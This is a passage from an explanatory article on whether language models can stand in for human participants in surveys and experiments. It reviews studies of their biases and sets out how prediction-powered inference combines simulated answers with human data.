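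Unpublished results give a cleaner test, and GPT-4 passed one such test in the *Nature* study of survey experiments. Miklian, Hoelscher and Katsos (2026) got a less encouraging result in *Stochastic Parrots or Singing in Harmony?* They surveyed 420 software developers in Silicon Valley, and as far as they knew, many of their 25 questions were new. The surprising findings included that 74% of the developers felt compelled to follow directives that clashed with their values, and that political centrists were the least concerned about ethics. Five leading AI systems then generated plausible-looking answers to the survey, but none reproduced the surprising findings.

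The five systems also resembled one another more than they resembled the developers. Their agreement doesn't confirm their answers, because they could all be repeating the same conventional wisdom about Silicon Valley. The *Nature* study and this one tested different abilities, because a model may predict how a message changes opinions without being able to predict what opinions an unusual group holds.

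A quicker check is to ask the model for the study's result. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes a test in which a model is given a paper's reference and main claim, but not its data, and is asked for the effect size. If the answer is within 0.05 standard deviations of the published value, the test flags the study as possibly memorised. An answer may be close by chance. A model that gets the number wrong may also have memorised the direction of the effect, so the lack of a flag is weak evidence that a study is safe to use.

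### Wording, answer order and model version

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that models' survey answers depend on the order and labels of the options. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites this as a reason not to treat such answers as direct measurements of what a population believes. It also tests two newer models for the same weakness by changing how a prompt presents the same person and question, then counting how many of the model's answers change.

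| Change to the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (same prompt run again), US survey | 1.1% | 2.6% |
| Options in reverse order, US survey | 9.8% | 10.8% |
| Options in reverse order, international survey | 14.3% | 22.6% |

On the US survey, describing the person in a sentence instead of a list changed about 9% of the answers. If all the changes went in the same direction, they would shift a result by about 9 percentage points, which is more than many messages do. Changes in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

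People respond to order too, so some sensitivity to it is humanlike. A model can also fail by responding too little when the meaning changes. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models did not react as people do to small rewordings that changed a text's meaning. If the chatbot told Anna that the remark "was" unfair instead of "sounds" unfair, a person in Anna's place might notice that it had taken her side without hearing from the colleagues, but the simulated Anna might not.

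Randomising the order of the options and averaging over several wordings of the persona prompt reduce the effect of arbitrary choices, but they can't correct a model's failure to respond to a change in meaning.

A prompt that worked well can also work less well when the model is replaced. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, tested different ways of writing personas on twelve models. Personas written for the particular scenario raised GPT-4.1's average score by 7.4 points out of 100 compared with plain demographic details, but lowered GPT-4.1-Mini's by 6.6. A developer who switches to a newer or cheaper model therefore has to repeat the comparison with people.

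### Ideal answers in place of behaviour

Security and privacy are good subjects for testing whether simulated people behave like real ones, because people's habits are often much worse than their intentions. Li and colleagues checked whether simulations reproduced 30 results from 15 studies of people. The results concerned attitudes, behaviour, or how different answers relate to each other. Each model's average score fell between 50 and 64 out of 100.

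In one of the original experiments, people who could choose which of their answers would be published disclosed more sensitive information than those who couldn't. Some of the simulations reversed this effect. Li and colleagues observe more broadly that simulated people often apply security rules too strictly. The simulated people may have treated the choice about publication as a warning, while real people found it reassuring.

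The scores for behaviour are harder to interpret than they look. They depend on how many times as common a behaviour is in one condition as in the other. No difference scores 50, and a hundredfold difference scores 100. Suppose 70% of people answer a sensitive question on a casual web page and 50% do on a formal one. The ratio is 1.4, so a simulation that reproduced both percentages exactly would score only

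50 + 50 · ln(1.4) / ln(100) ≈ 54.

A score above 95 requires a ratio of more than 60. Li and colleagues present such scores as good alignment, but most human effects are far smaller, so these scores more likely reflect exaggeration. Scores below 50 are easier to interpret because they mean the effect went in the wrong direction.

A persona prompt can lead a model to give an ideal answer. Li and colleagues asked simulated people a survey question about shredding or burning personal documents. When the prompt described in general terms how each person felt about privacy, 461 of 759 chose the highest of five ratings, and 125 mentioned practical obstacles such as not owning a shredder. When the prompt instead described attitudes relevant to the questionnaire, 754 of 759 chose the highest rating, and only one mentioned lacking the equipment. Similarly, a prompt that describes Anna as someone who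 copes well with criticism could lead the model to simulate perfect coping every time.

Li and colleagues also told the models to weigh convenience, effort, trust and risk, as people do in everyday decisions. Across four models, this raised the average behaviour score by about 3 points and lowered the average attitude score by about 2. They explain that the prompt moved the simulated people's reasoning closer to how people act and further from how they say they would act. Real people also give somewhat idealised answers in surveys, so a simulated person who admits to cutting corners can match their behaviour better but their survey answers worse.

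Kutzner and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the gap between intention and behaviour in simulated people with the gap in real people. They cite a 2026 study by Choi and colleagues in which beliefs predicted what people shared almost perfectly in simulated people but only moderately in real people. A simulation with this fault would overestimate the effect of any campaign that works by changing people's minds.

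Clicks are a simple behaviour to compare. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *What Would GPT Click*, collected 12 studies in which 3,431 people saw pictures of websites, apps or diagrams and clicked where they would go first to complete a task. Earlier research had often used more artificial situations, such as the 11–20 game studied by Gao and colleagues. In that game, two players each ask for 11 to 20 units of money, and a player earns a bonus for asking for exactly one unit less than the other. Models' strategies differed from people's, but a designer could reasonably doubt that this matters for a website.

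Kuric and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the picture, a list of the clickable elements and a description of the whole group of participants, then asked how many people would click each element. Its top choice matched the people's in 71% of the 45 tasks, but its predicted distribution of clicks differed significantly from theirs in 53%. GPT-4.1 usually gave nearly all the clicks to one element whose label was related to the task. People made the mistakes that a designer runs the test to find, such as clicking on things with misleadingly similar labels or going to the contact page when they were lost.

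When GPT-4.1 simulated each person separately, the results were much worse. All the simulated people together clicked an average of 1.2 different elements per task, compared with 9.0 for the real people, and the distribution of clicks differed significantly in 96% of tasks. The simulated comments were also too positive, while real participants wrote things like "meh, standard" and "I gave up". Some simulated people invented problems, such as slow loading, although they had been shown a still picture.

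The researchers work at or with UXtweak, a company whose platform runs such tests with people, so they have a commercial reason to find fault with simulated participants. They ran each version of the simulation only once, but repeated runs differed little in a pretest. The difference between 1.2 and 9.0 elements is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it.

### Where simulation did best and worst

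Chen, Zhu and Zheng's July 2026 benchmark tests whether a language model predicts survey answers any better than simple statistics. It uses ten questions about social attitudes in the United States from the General Social Survey and 16 questions about values in 63 countries from the World Values Survey. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B received each person's demographic details and either chose one answer or gave a probability for every option.

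Chen and colleagues compared synthetic participants with four programs fitted to other respondents' answers. The first always gave the most common answer overall, and the second gave the most common answer among people with similar demographics. The other two were a logistic regression and a random forest.

| Exact answers predicted | US attitudes | World values |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic lookup | 58.9% | 38.8% |
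| Best result from a language model | 58.9% | 27.7% |
| Worst result from a language model | 49.6% | 17.0% |

The logistic regression did even better on US attitudes, at 62.2%. On world values, scoring only exact matches makes the models look worse than they are, because most questions have ten options and a near miss counts as a failure. The best models' single answers were off by about 1.8 points and the lookup's by 1.7.

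The models did best at estimating how a whole population's answers were distributed, particularly when they gave probabilities. On US attitudes, their distributions differed from the human ones by 0.011 to 0.023 when they gave probabilities and by 0.056 to 0.090 when they gave single answers, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). For a researcher who needs only the overall distribution, asking for probabilities therefore works better than simulating people one at a time.

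Simulated participants did worst at describing differences between groups, which they exaggerated. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave single answers, a developer looking for the group with the strongest opinion would have picked the wrong one in half of the US comparisons and 72% of the international ones. Part of this error comes from the small size of the simulated samples, since the human figures came from the full surveys. With about 100 simulated people per question, each of the seven political groups on the US survey has about 14 members. Even with real people, the highest and lowest of seven groups that small could easily differ by 30 points by chance. But small samples can't explain the most extreme cases. Political views accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but for up to 67% in the simulated answers.

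### What have newer models improved?

Larger models now give almost no unusable answers. In the July 2026 benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B failed to return valid probabilities for 85% of the international questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 40%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B never failed. The Artificial Societies Benchmark showed that paraphrasing a question rarely changes a current model's answer. However, reversing the options still changed many of Sonnet 4.6's answers.

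Synthetic participants show more knowledge than the people they simulate, and this excess has not decreased. In Balog and Bakken's August 2026 study, Gemini 3.7 Flash played a fifth-grader even less realistically than the weaker Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answering 98.5% of questions correctly compared with 97.2%. Lee and colleagues' October 2026 study found a similar problem with opinions.

Newer models idealise human behaviour only slightly less than older ones, if at all. GPT-5 models averaged 59.9 on Li and colleagues' tests, compared with 57.0 for GPT-4.1 models, and letting GPT-5 reason for longer did not help. In the click study, GPT-5.2 with reasoning spread its clicks over 6.5 elements per task, compared with 5.4 for GPT-4.1, but did not match people's clicks any better. Neither study included models released since, such as GPT-5.6.

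Memorised studies may become a bigger problem with each new model, because an experiment that was unpublished when GPT-4 was trained may well be in its successors' training data. Researchers therefore need new human data to test each generation fairly. Bose's tests used only open-weight models, so they can't show how much the leading commercial models rely on recall.

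## How can simulated reactions be combined with human data?

A psychologist who has simulated people's reactions to reply B can use the results in place of human data, or collect some human reactions to reply B and use them to correct the simulation. Correction gives a sound estimate of the average reaction even if the simulator is badly biased. So far, however, it has only slightly reduced the number of human participants researchers need.

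In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) distinguish between substituting simulated answers for human ones and correcting simulated answers with human data. To substitute, researchers first compare simulated and human answers in studies where they have both. If the two look close enough on one of the kinds of match described earlier, they use only simulated answers for new, related questions. To correct the simulation, which Hullman and colleagues call statistical calibration, researchers also collect human answers to the new questions.

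### Why "close enough" gives no guarantee

A model's good match with people on old questions is weak evidence of how well it will match them on a new one if the old questions were in its training data. Hullman and colleagues note that only one of the 53 comparisons of models with people reviewed in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on new material. That was the study of survey experiments by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues.

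Small errors can also seriously distort results if they are correlated with something the researcher is studying. Suppose a simulator overstates the anger of conscientious people by half a point and understates everyone else's by half a point. If the two groups are equally large, its average error is zero, but its estimate of the difference between them is off by a full point. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly. A regression that used those labels was still off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

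A researcher can safely substitute simulated reactions for human data only if she knows that the simulator's errors don't change her estimate, and if she knew that, she would hardly need the simulation.

A psychologist can estimate a simulator's average error by testing a random sample of its predictions on people, an approach Hullman and colleagues credit to Manning and Horton. If she has forty wordings of a reply, she can pick ten at random, test them on people, and measure how far off the simulator is. The random choice makes the average error on those ten a fair estimate of the average over all forty, even if the model has memorised some of them. The estimate doesn't tell her which of the other thirty the simulator gets wrong.

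### How the correction works

The most common method of correction is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It needs n people who have both a real and a simulated answer, and N further simulated people. The estimate of the average reaction is

human mean + w × (mean of the N simulated answers − mean simulated answer of the n people),

where w is a weight, usually between 0 and 1.

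Suppose 100 people read reply B and rate their anger at 4.0 on average. The psychologist simulates the same 100 people and gets an average of 5.5. Then she simulates 10,000 others from the same population and gets 5.7. With a weight of 0.5, her estimate is

4.0 + 0.5 × (5.7 − 5.5) = 4.1.

The simulator overstates anger by about 1.5 points in both simulated averages, so subtracting one from the other removes the error. The remaining difference of 0.2 suggests that the 100 people she recruited are slightly calmer by temperament than the population as a whole, so she adjusts her estimate slightly upward. The simulated answers correct for chance differences between the people she recruited and the population.

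In symbols, let μ be the true average reaction in the population and m the simulator's average for the same population. Over many repetitions of the study, the estimate averages

μ + w × (m − m) = μ,

however far m is from μ.

The two m's are equal only if both groups come from the same population. If the 100 people are students and the 10,000 simulated people are accountants, the difference of 0.2 may just be the difference between students and accountants. The prompts must also be of the same kind. If the psychologist gives the model long interviews for the 100 people and only age and sex for the others, the two simulated averages can have different biases, which won't cancel. The model also must not have learned from the 100 people's answers, because it would then predict them better than it predicts anyone else's.

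To estimate the effect of giving reply B instead of reply A, the psychologist corrects the average for each reply and subtracts A's from B's. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, derive several versions of this method for randomised experiments. In one, the model reacts to both replies as each of the further simulated people, and the psychologist averages the differences. A simulated person's general irritability affects both reactions, so it largely cancels out and the psychologist needs fewer simulated people.

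User drift doesn't bias the corrected effect. If reply A leads the model to simulate harder-working people, it does so for both the 100 and the 10,000, so the subtraction removes the resulting error along with the others. A bad simulator, however, adds little or no precision.

### How many people is a simulation worth?

How much precision the simulation adds depends on the correlation ρ between people's real and simulated answers. Write Y for a real answer, Ŷ for the simulated one, and σ and s for their standard deviations. The variance of the estimate is

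Var(Y − wŶ) / n + w²s² / N.

With a very large N the second term vanishes. The first contains

Var(Y − wŶ) = σ² − 2wρσs + w²s²,

which is smallest when w = ρσ/s. At that weight it equals σ²(1 − ρ²), so the variance of the estimate is σ²(1 − ρ²)/n. The human answers alone would give σ²/n. The corrected estimate is therefore as precise as one from

n / (1 − ρ²)

people without any simulation. For 100 people and a correlation of 0.6, that is 100/0.64, or about 156 people. For a correlation of 0.3 it is 100/0.91, or about 110. With a limited N, the ρ² in this formula becomes ρ²/(1 + n/N).

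| Correlation between real and simulated answers | 100 further simulated people | 1,000 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 101 | 101 | 101 |
| 0.3 | 105 | 109 | 110 |
| 0.6 | 122 | 149 | 156 |
| 0.9 | 168 | 379 | 526 |

Using ten simulated people for each real one achieves most of the possible gain unless the correlation is very high. Increasing the gain much further requires a better simulator. People's inconsistency also limits the gain. If their answers on two occasions correlate at 0.7, even a simulator that captured everything stable about them would have a ρ² of only about 0.7, so 100 people would give about as much precision as 333 would without the simulator.

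If real and simulated answers vary equally and correlate at 0.3, the best weight for the simulated answers is 0.3. A weight of 1 would raise the variance of the estimated mean by 40%, so 100 people would give only as much precision as 71 would without the simulation. Software normally estimates the best weight from the people who have both kinds of answer. A useless simulator should get a weight near zero, which leaves the human mean almost unchanged.

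The correlation in these formulas measures whether the people who are angrier than average are also the ones the model predicts will be angrier than average. The 0.85 that Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported can't be used here because it was calculated across the effects of different experiments, not across individuals. When the psychologist estimates an effect, she has to calculate the correlation among people who received the same reply. Otherwise, a simulator that predicted only that reply B calms people would produce a positive correlation even if it couldn't predict how individuals differ.

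### What researchers have gained so far

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, applied the method to experiments. They treat human answers as the standard and simulated answers only as "potentially informative observations". According to Hullman and colleagues, adding 100,000 simulated decisions in moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones in this study gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. By the formula above, this corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.35.

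Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested the method on surveys by estimating how many calories Americans eat in a day, how people compare their standard of living with their parents', and how well people think Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. They used four small or inexpensive models and corrected each simulation with the answers of 100 people. The errors in the table are percentages of the true average and are averaged over the three questions.

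| How the model simulated people | Error without correction | Error with correction | Gain in precision, as extra people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic details | 55.6% | 4.3% | 2.6% to 6.1% |
| Persona based on earlier answers | 50.8% | 5.4% | 1.0% to 14.2% |
| Training on the same people's earlier answers | 34.7% | 2.8% | 1.0% to 2.8% |
| Training on other survey data | 86.2% | 3.5% | 1.3% to 1.9% |

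Most of the drop in error came from the 100 people's answers. The best weights on the simulated answers averaged about 0.15 for calories, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the corrected estimates were close to the plain average of the human answers. The last column shows what the simulation added. With the weight fixed at 1, every combination of method and question gave a less precise estimate than the human answers alone.

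Krsteski and colleagues also asked how to divide 1,000 human answers between training the model and correcting it, since the same answers can't be used for both. On the calorie question, the error was smallest with 200 for training and 800 for correction. Using more answers for training made the estimates more precise on average but less accurate, and the gain in precision was very uncertain.

A correction that works for the whole population can increase the error for part of it. In Krsteski and colleagues' results, correction reduced the error in calories for six of the seven groups, including from 13.9% to 8.7% for men, but raised it from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. If the psychologist cares about how women react to reply B, she has to correct their average separately, which requires enough women in the human sample.

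### Can digital twins replace some of the participants?

Detailed digital twins should do better, because the method benefits from knowledge of individuals. In a September 2026 study, Wang and colleagues tested this with 12 classic experiments on judgement and decision-making. For the twins, GPT-4.1-mini had simulated each of 2,058 Americans from a profile based on more than 500 of that person's answers.

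The median correlation between people's responses and those of their simulated twins within a condition was 0.028. In ten of the 12 experiments, the correlation was below 0.10. At that level, a sample of 100 people combined with unlimited twins would be no more informative than a sample of 101 people alone. The highest correlation was 0.260, which would raise that figure to about 107 people.

The twins could match the average effect without predicting how individuals would differ. Describing options as gains or losses changed people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94, which many researchers would call a successful replication. But the correlation was 0.003, so the twins' answers were practically no help in predicting who would answer differently from the rest. In another experiment, the correlation was 0.260 even though the twins' average effect had the wrong sign.

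Wang and colleagues then considered a common misfortune, a study that has recruited only 90% of the people it planned for. To make up the missing 10%, twins need a correlation of at least

√(1 − 0.9) ≈ 0.32.

None of the 12 experiments reached it, and the twins never made up the shortfall in 500 repetitions of each experiment. In a smaller planned study, with 114 of 128 people recruited, the best experiment appeared to succeed in 17.8% of repetitions, probably because the estimated correlation came out too high by chance. In those repetitions, the variance fell by only 2.9%, but making up the shortfall required a reduction of about 11%.

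The profiles may have contained little about these tasks, so Wang and colleagues added a study of how much Democrats and Republicans overestimate the other side's hostility, where a person's party is plainly relevant. GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation of six models, at 0.222. Qwen3.8-27B came closer to the human averages but had a lower correlation, 0.187. Adding the simulations reduced variance by at most 6.9%, using a weight calculated from all the human data. When they estimated the weight from a small human sample, as a researcher would have to, adding the simulations often made the result less precise.

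Appraisals might be more predictable. With the correlation of 0.555 that Peng, Gui and colleagues found for lack of control, the correction would make an estimate from 100 people about as precise as one from 145 people without it. But that result was exceptional, and nobody seems to have tried the correction on reactions to a chatbot.

Small gains can still be worthwhile when simulated answers are cheap. Van Loon and Kanopka's guide to their free software, *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026), uses example prices of $5 for a human answer and one cent for a simulated one. If real and simulated answers correlate at 0.2, adding 1,000 simulated people to 100 real ones is worth about four more participants, or $19. The simulated answers cost $11, so the saving is $8 before counting the psychologist's time. The guide's own example shows a much larger gain,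 with 200 people worth about 380, but it uses invented data in which real and simulated answers correlate at roughly 0.6 to 0.8.

In *Validating language models as study participants*, Jessica Hullman (2025) expects the gains from adding simulated answers to usually stay modest in psychology, where people's answers are noisy and hard for any method to predict. Hullman and colleagues add that a researcher needs a fair number of human answers to estimate the simulator's bias reliably, and those answers may be enough on their own. They see a stronger case for combining the two in areas such as health, where a little extra precision can matter a great deal and participants are expensive.

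### What correction can't recover

The method estimates averages and average effects, but not how Anna would have reacted to reply B, because it doesn't correct individual simulated answers. The psychologist could subtract the simulator's average error of 1.5 points from the simulated Anna's anger, but the simulated value for Anna may already have been right, or too low. In *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, Gligorić describes women in their late sixties with similar weights and no special diet, whom the models couldn't tell apart even though their intake ranged from about 500 to 2,500 calories a day.

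Correction also requires human data for the condition being corrected, because the simulator's error can differ between conditions. Simulator 1 from the earlier example predicted distress of 5 after both replies, while people reported 6 after reply A and 4 after reply B. If the psychologist had human ratings only for reply A, she would find the simulator 1 point too low and might add 1 point to both predictions, giving 6 and 6. The estimate for reply B would then be off by 2 points instead of 1, and the estimated effect would still be zero.

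The same problem arises with a new population. Wang and colleagues measured the models' errors for participants in the study of partisans, then used those errors to correct simulations of 1,387 Democrats and Republicans from the digital-twin dataset. Those 1,387 people had never answered the questions about partisan hostility, so nobody could check whether the corrected estimates were accurate for them.

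### The case for using simulations uncorrected

Many researchers who reject substituting simulations for human data still support using them to decide what to study. In *Science*, Grossmann, Feinberg and colleagues (2023) argued that simulated participants could at least help generate hypotheses, which human studies would then test. Hullman and colleagues consider this use less risky than substitution, and Wang and colleagues accept it even for twins that fail their test. If a simulation suggests a wrong hypothesis, the human study should show that it is wrong.

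Gligorić recommends simulated respondents for testing survey questions. A researcher might compare "How often do you eat fruit?" with "Yesterday, did you eat any fruit?" and look for ambiguous wording or answers that pile up at one end of the scale. An article from Stanford (2025) also lists pilot studies as a use, along with estimating how many participants a study needs. Using simulations to estimate sample size is hard to defend without correction, because they tend to make the required sample look too small.

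Hullman and colleagues also warn that piloting on a simulator can produce many false leads. They report that in the large replication by Cui, Li and Zhou, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. If 10 of 100 candidate replies really calm people, a simulation with those upper rates would flag about 8 of the 10 and about 75 of the other 90. Roughly one in ten flagged replies would work, which is no better than choosing at random. Ranking the replies by the size of the simulated effect should work better than testing for significance, but Hullman and colleagues expect such rankings to be coarser than they look. They suggest that laboratories publish their simulated screening results next to the human results, so that others can learn how coarse the rankings are.

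Language models can also help researchers plan studies, even if they don't imitate people well. Hullman proposes asking a model to generate artificial data under assumptions the researcher chooses. The psychologist could request one dataset in which reply B calms everybody by 2 points, and another in which it calms half of the people by 4 points and does nothing for the rest. The average effect is −2 in both. If she can't tell the two datasets apart with her planned analysis, she can change the analysis before she recruits anyone.
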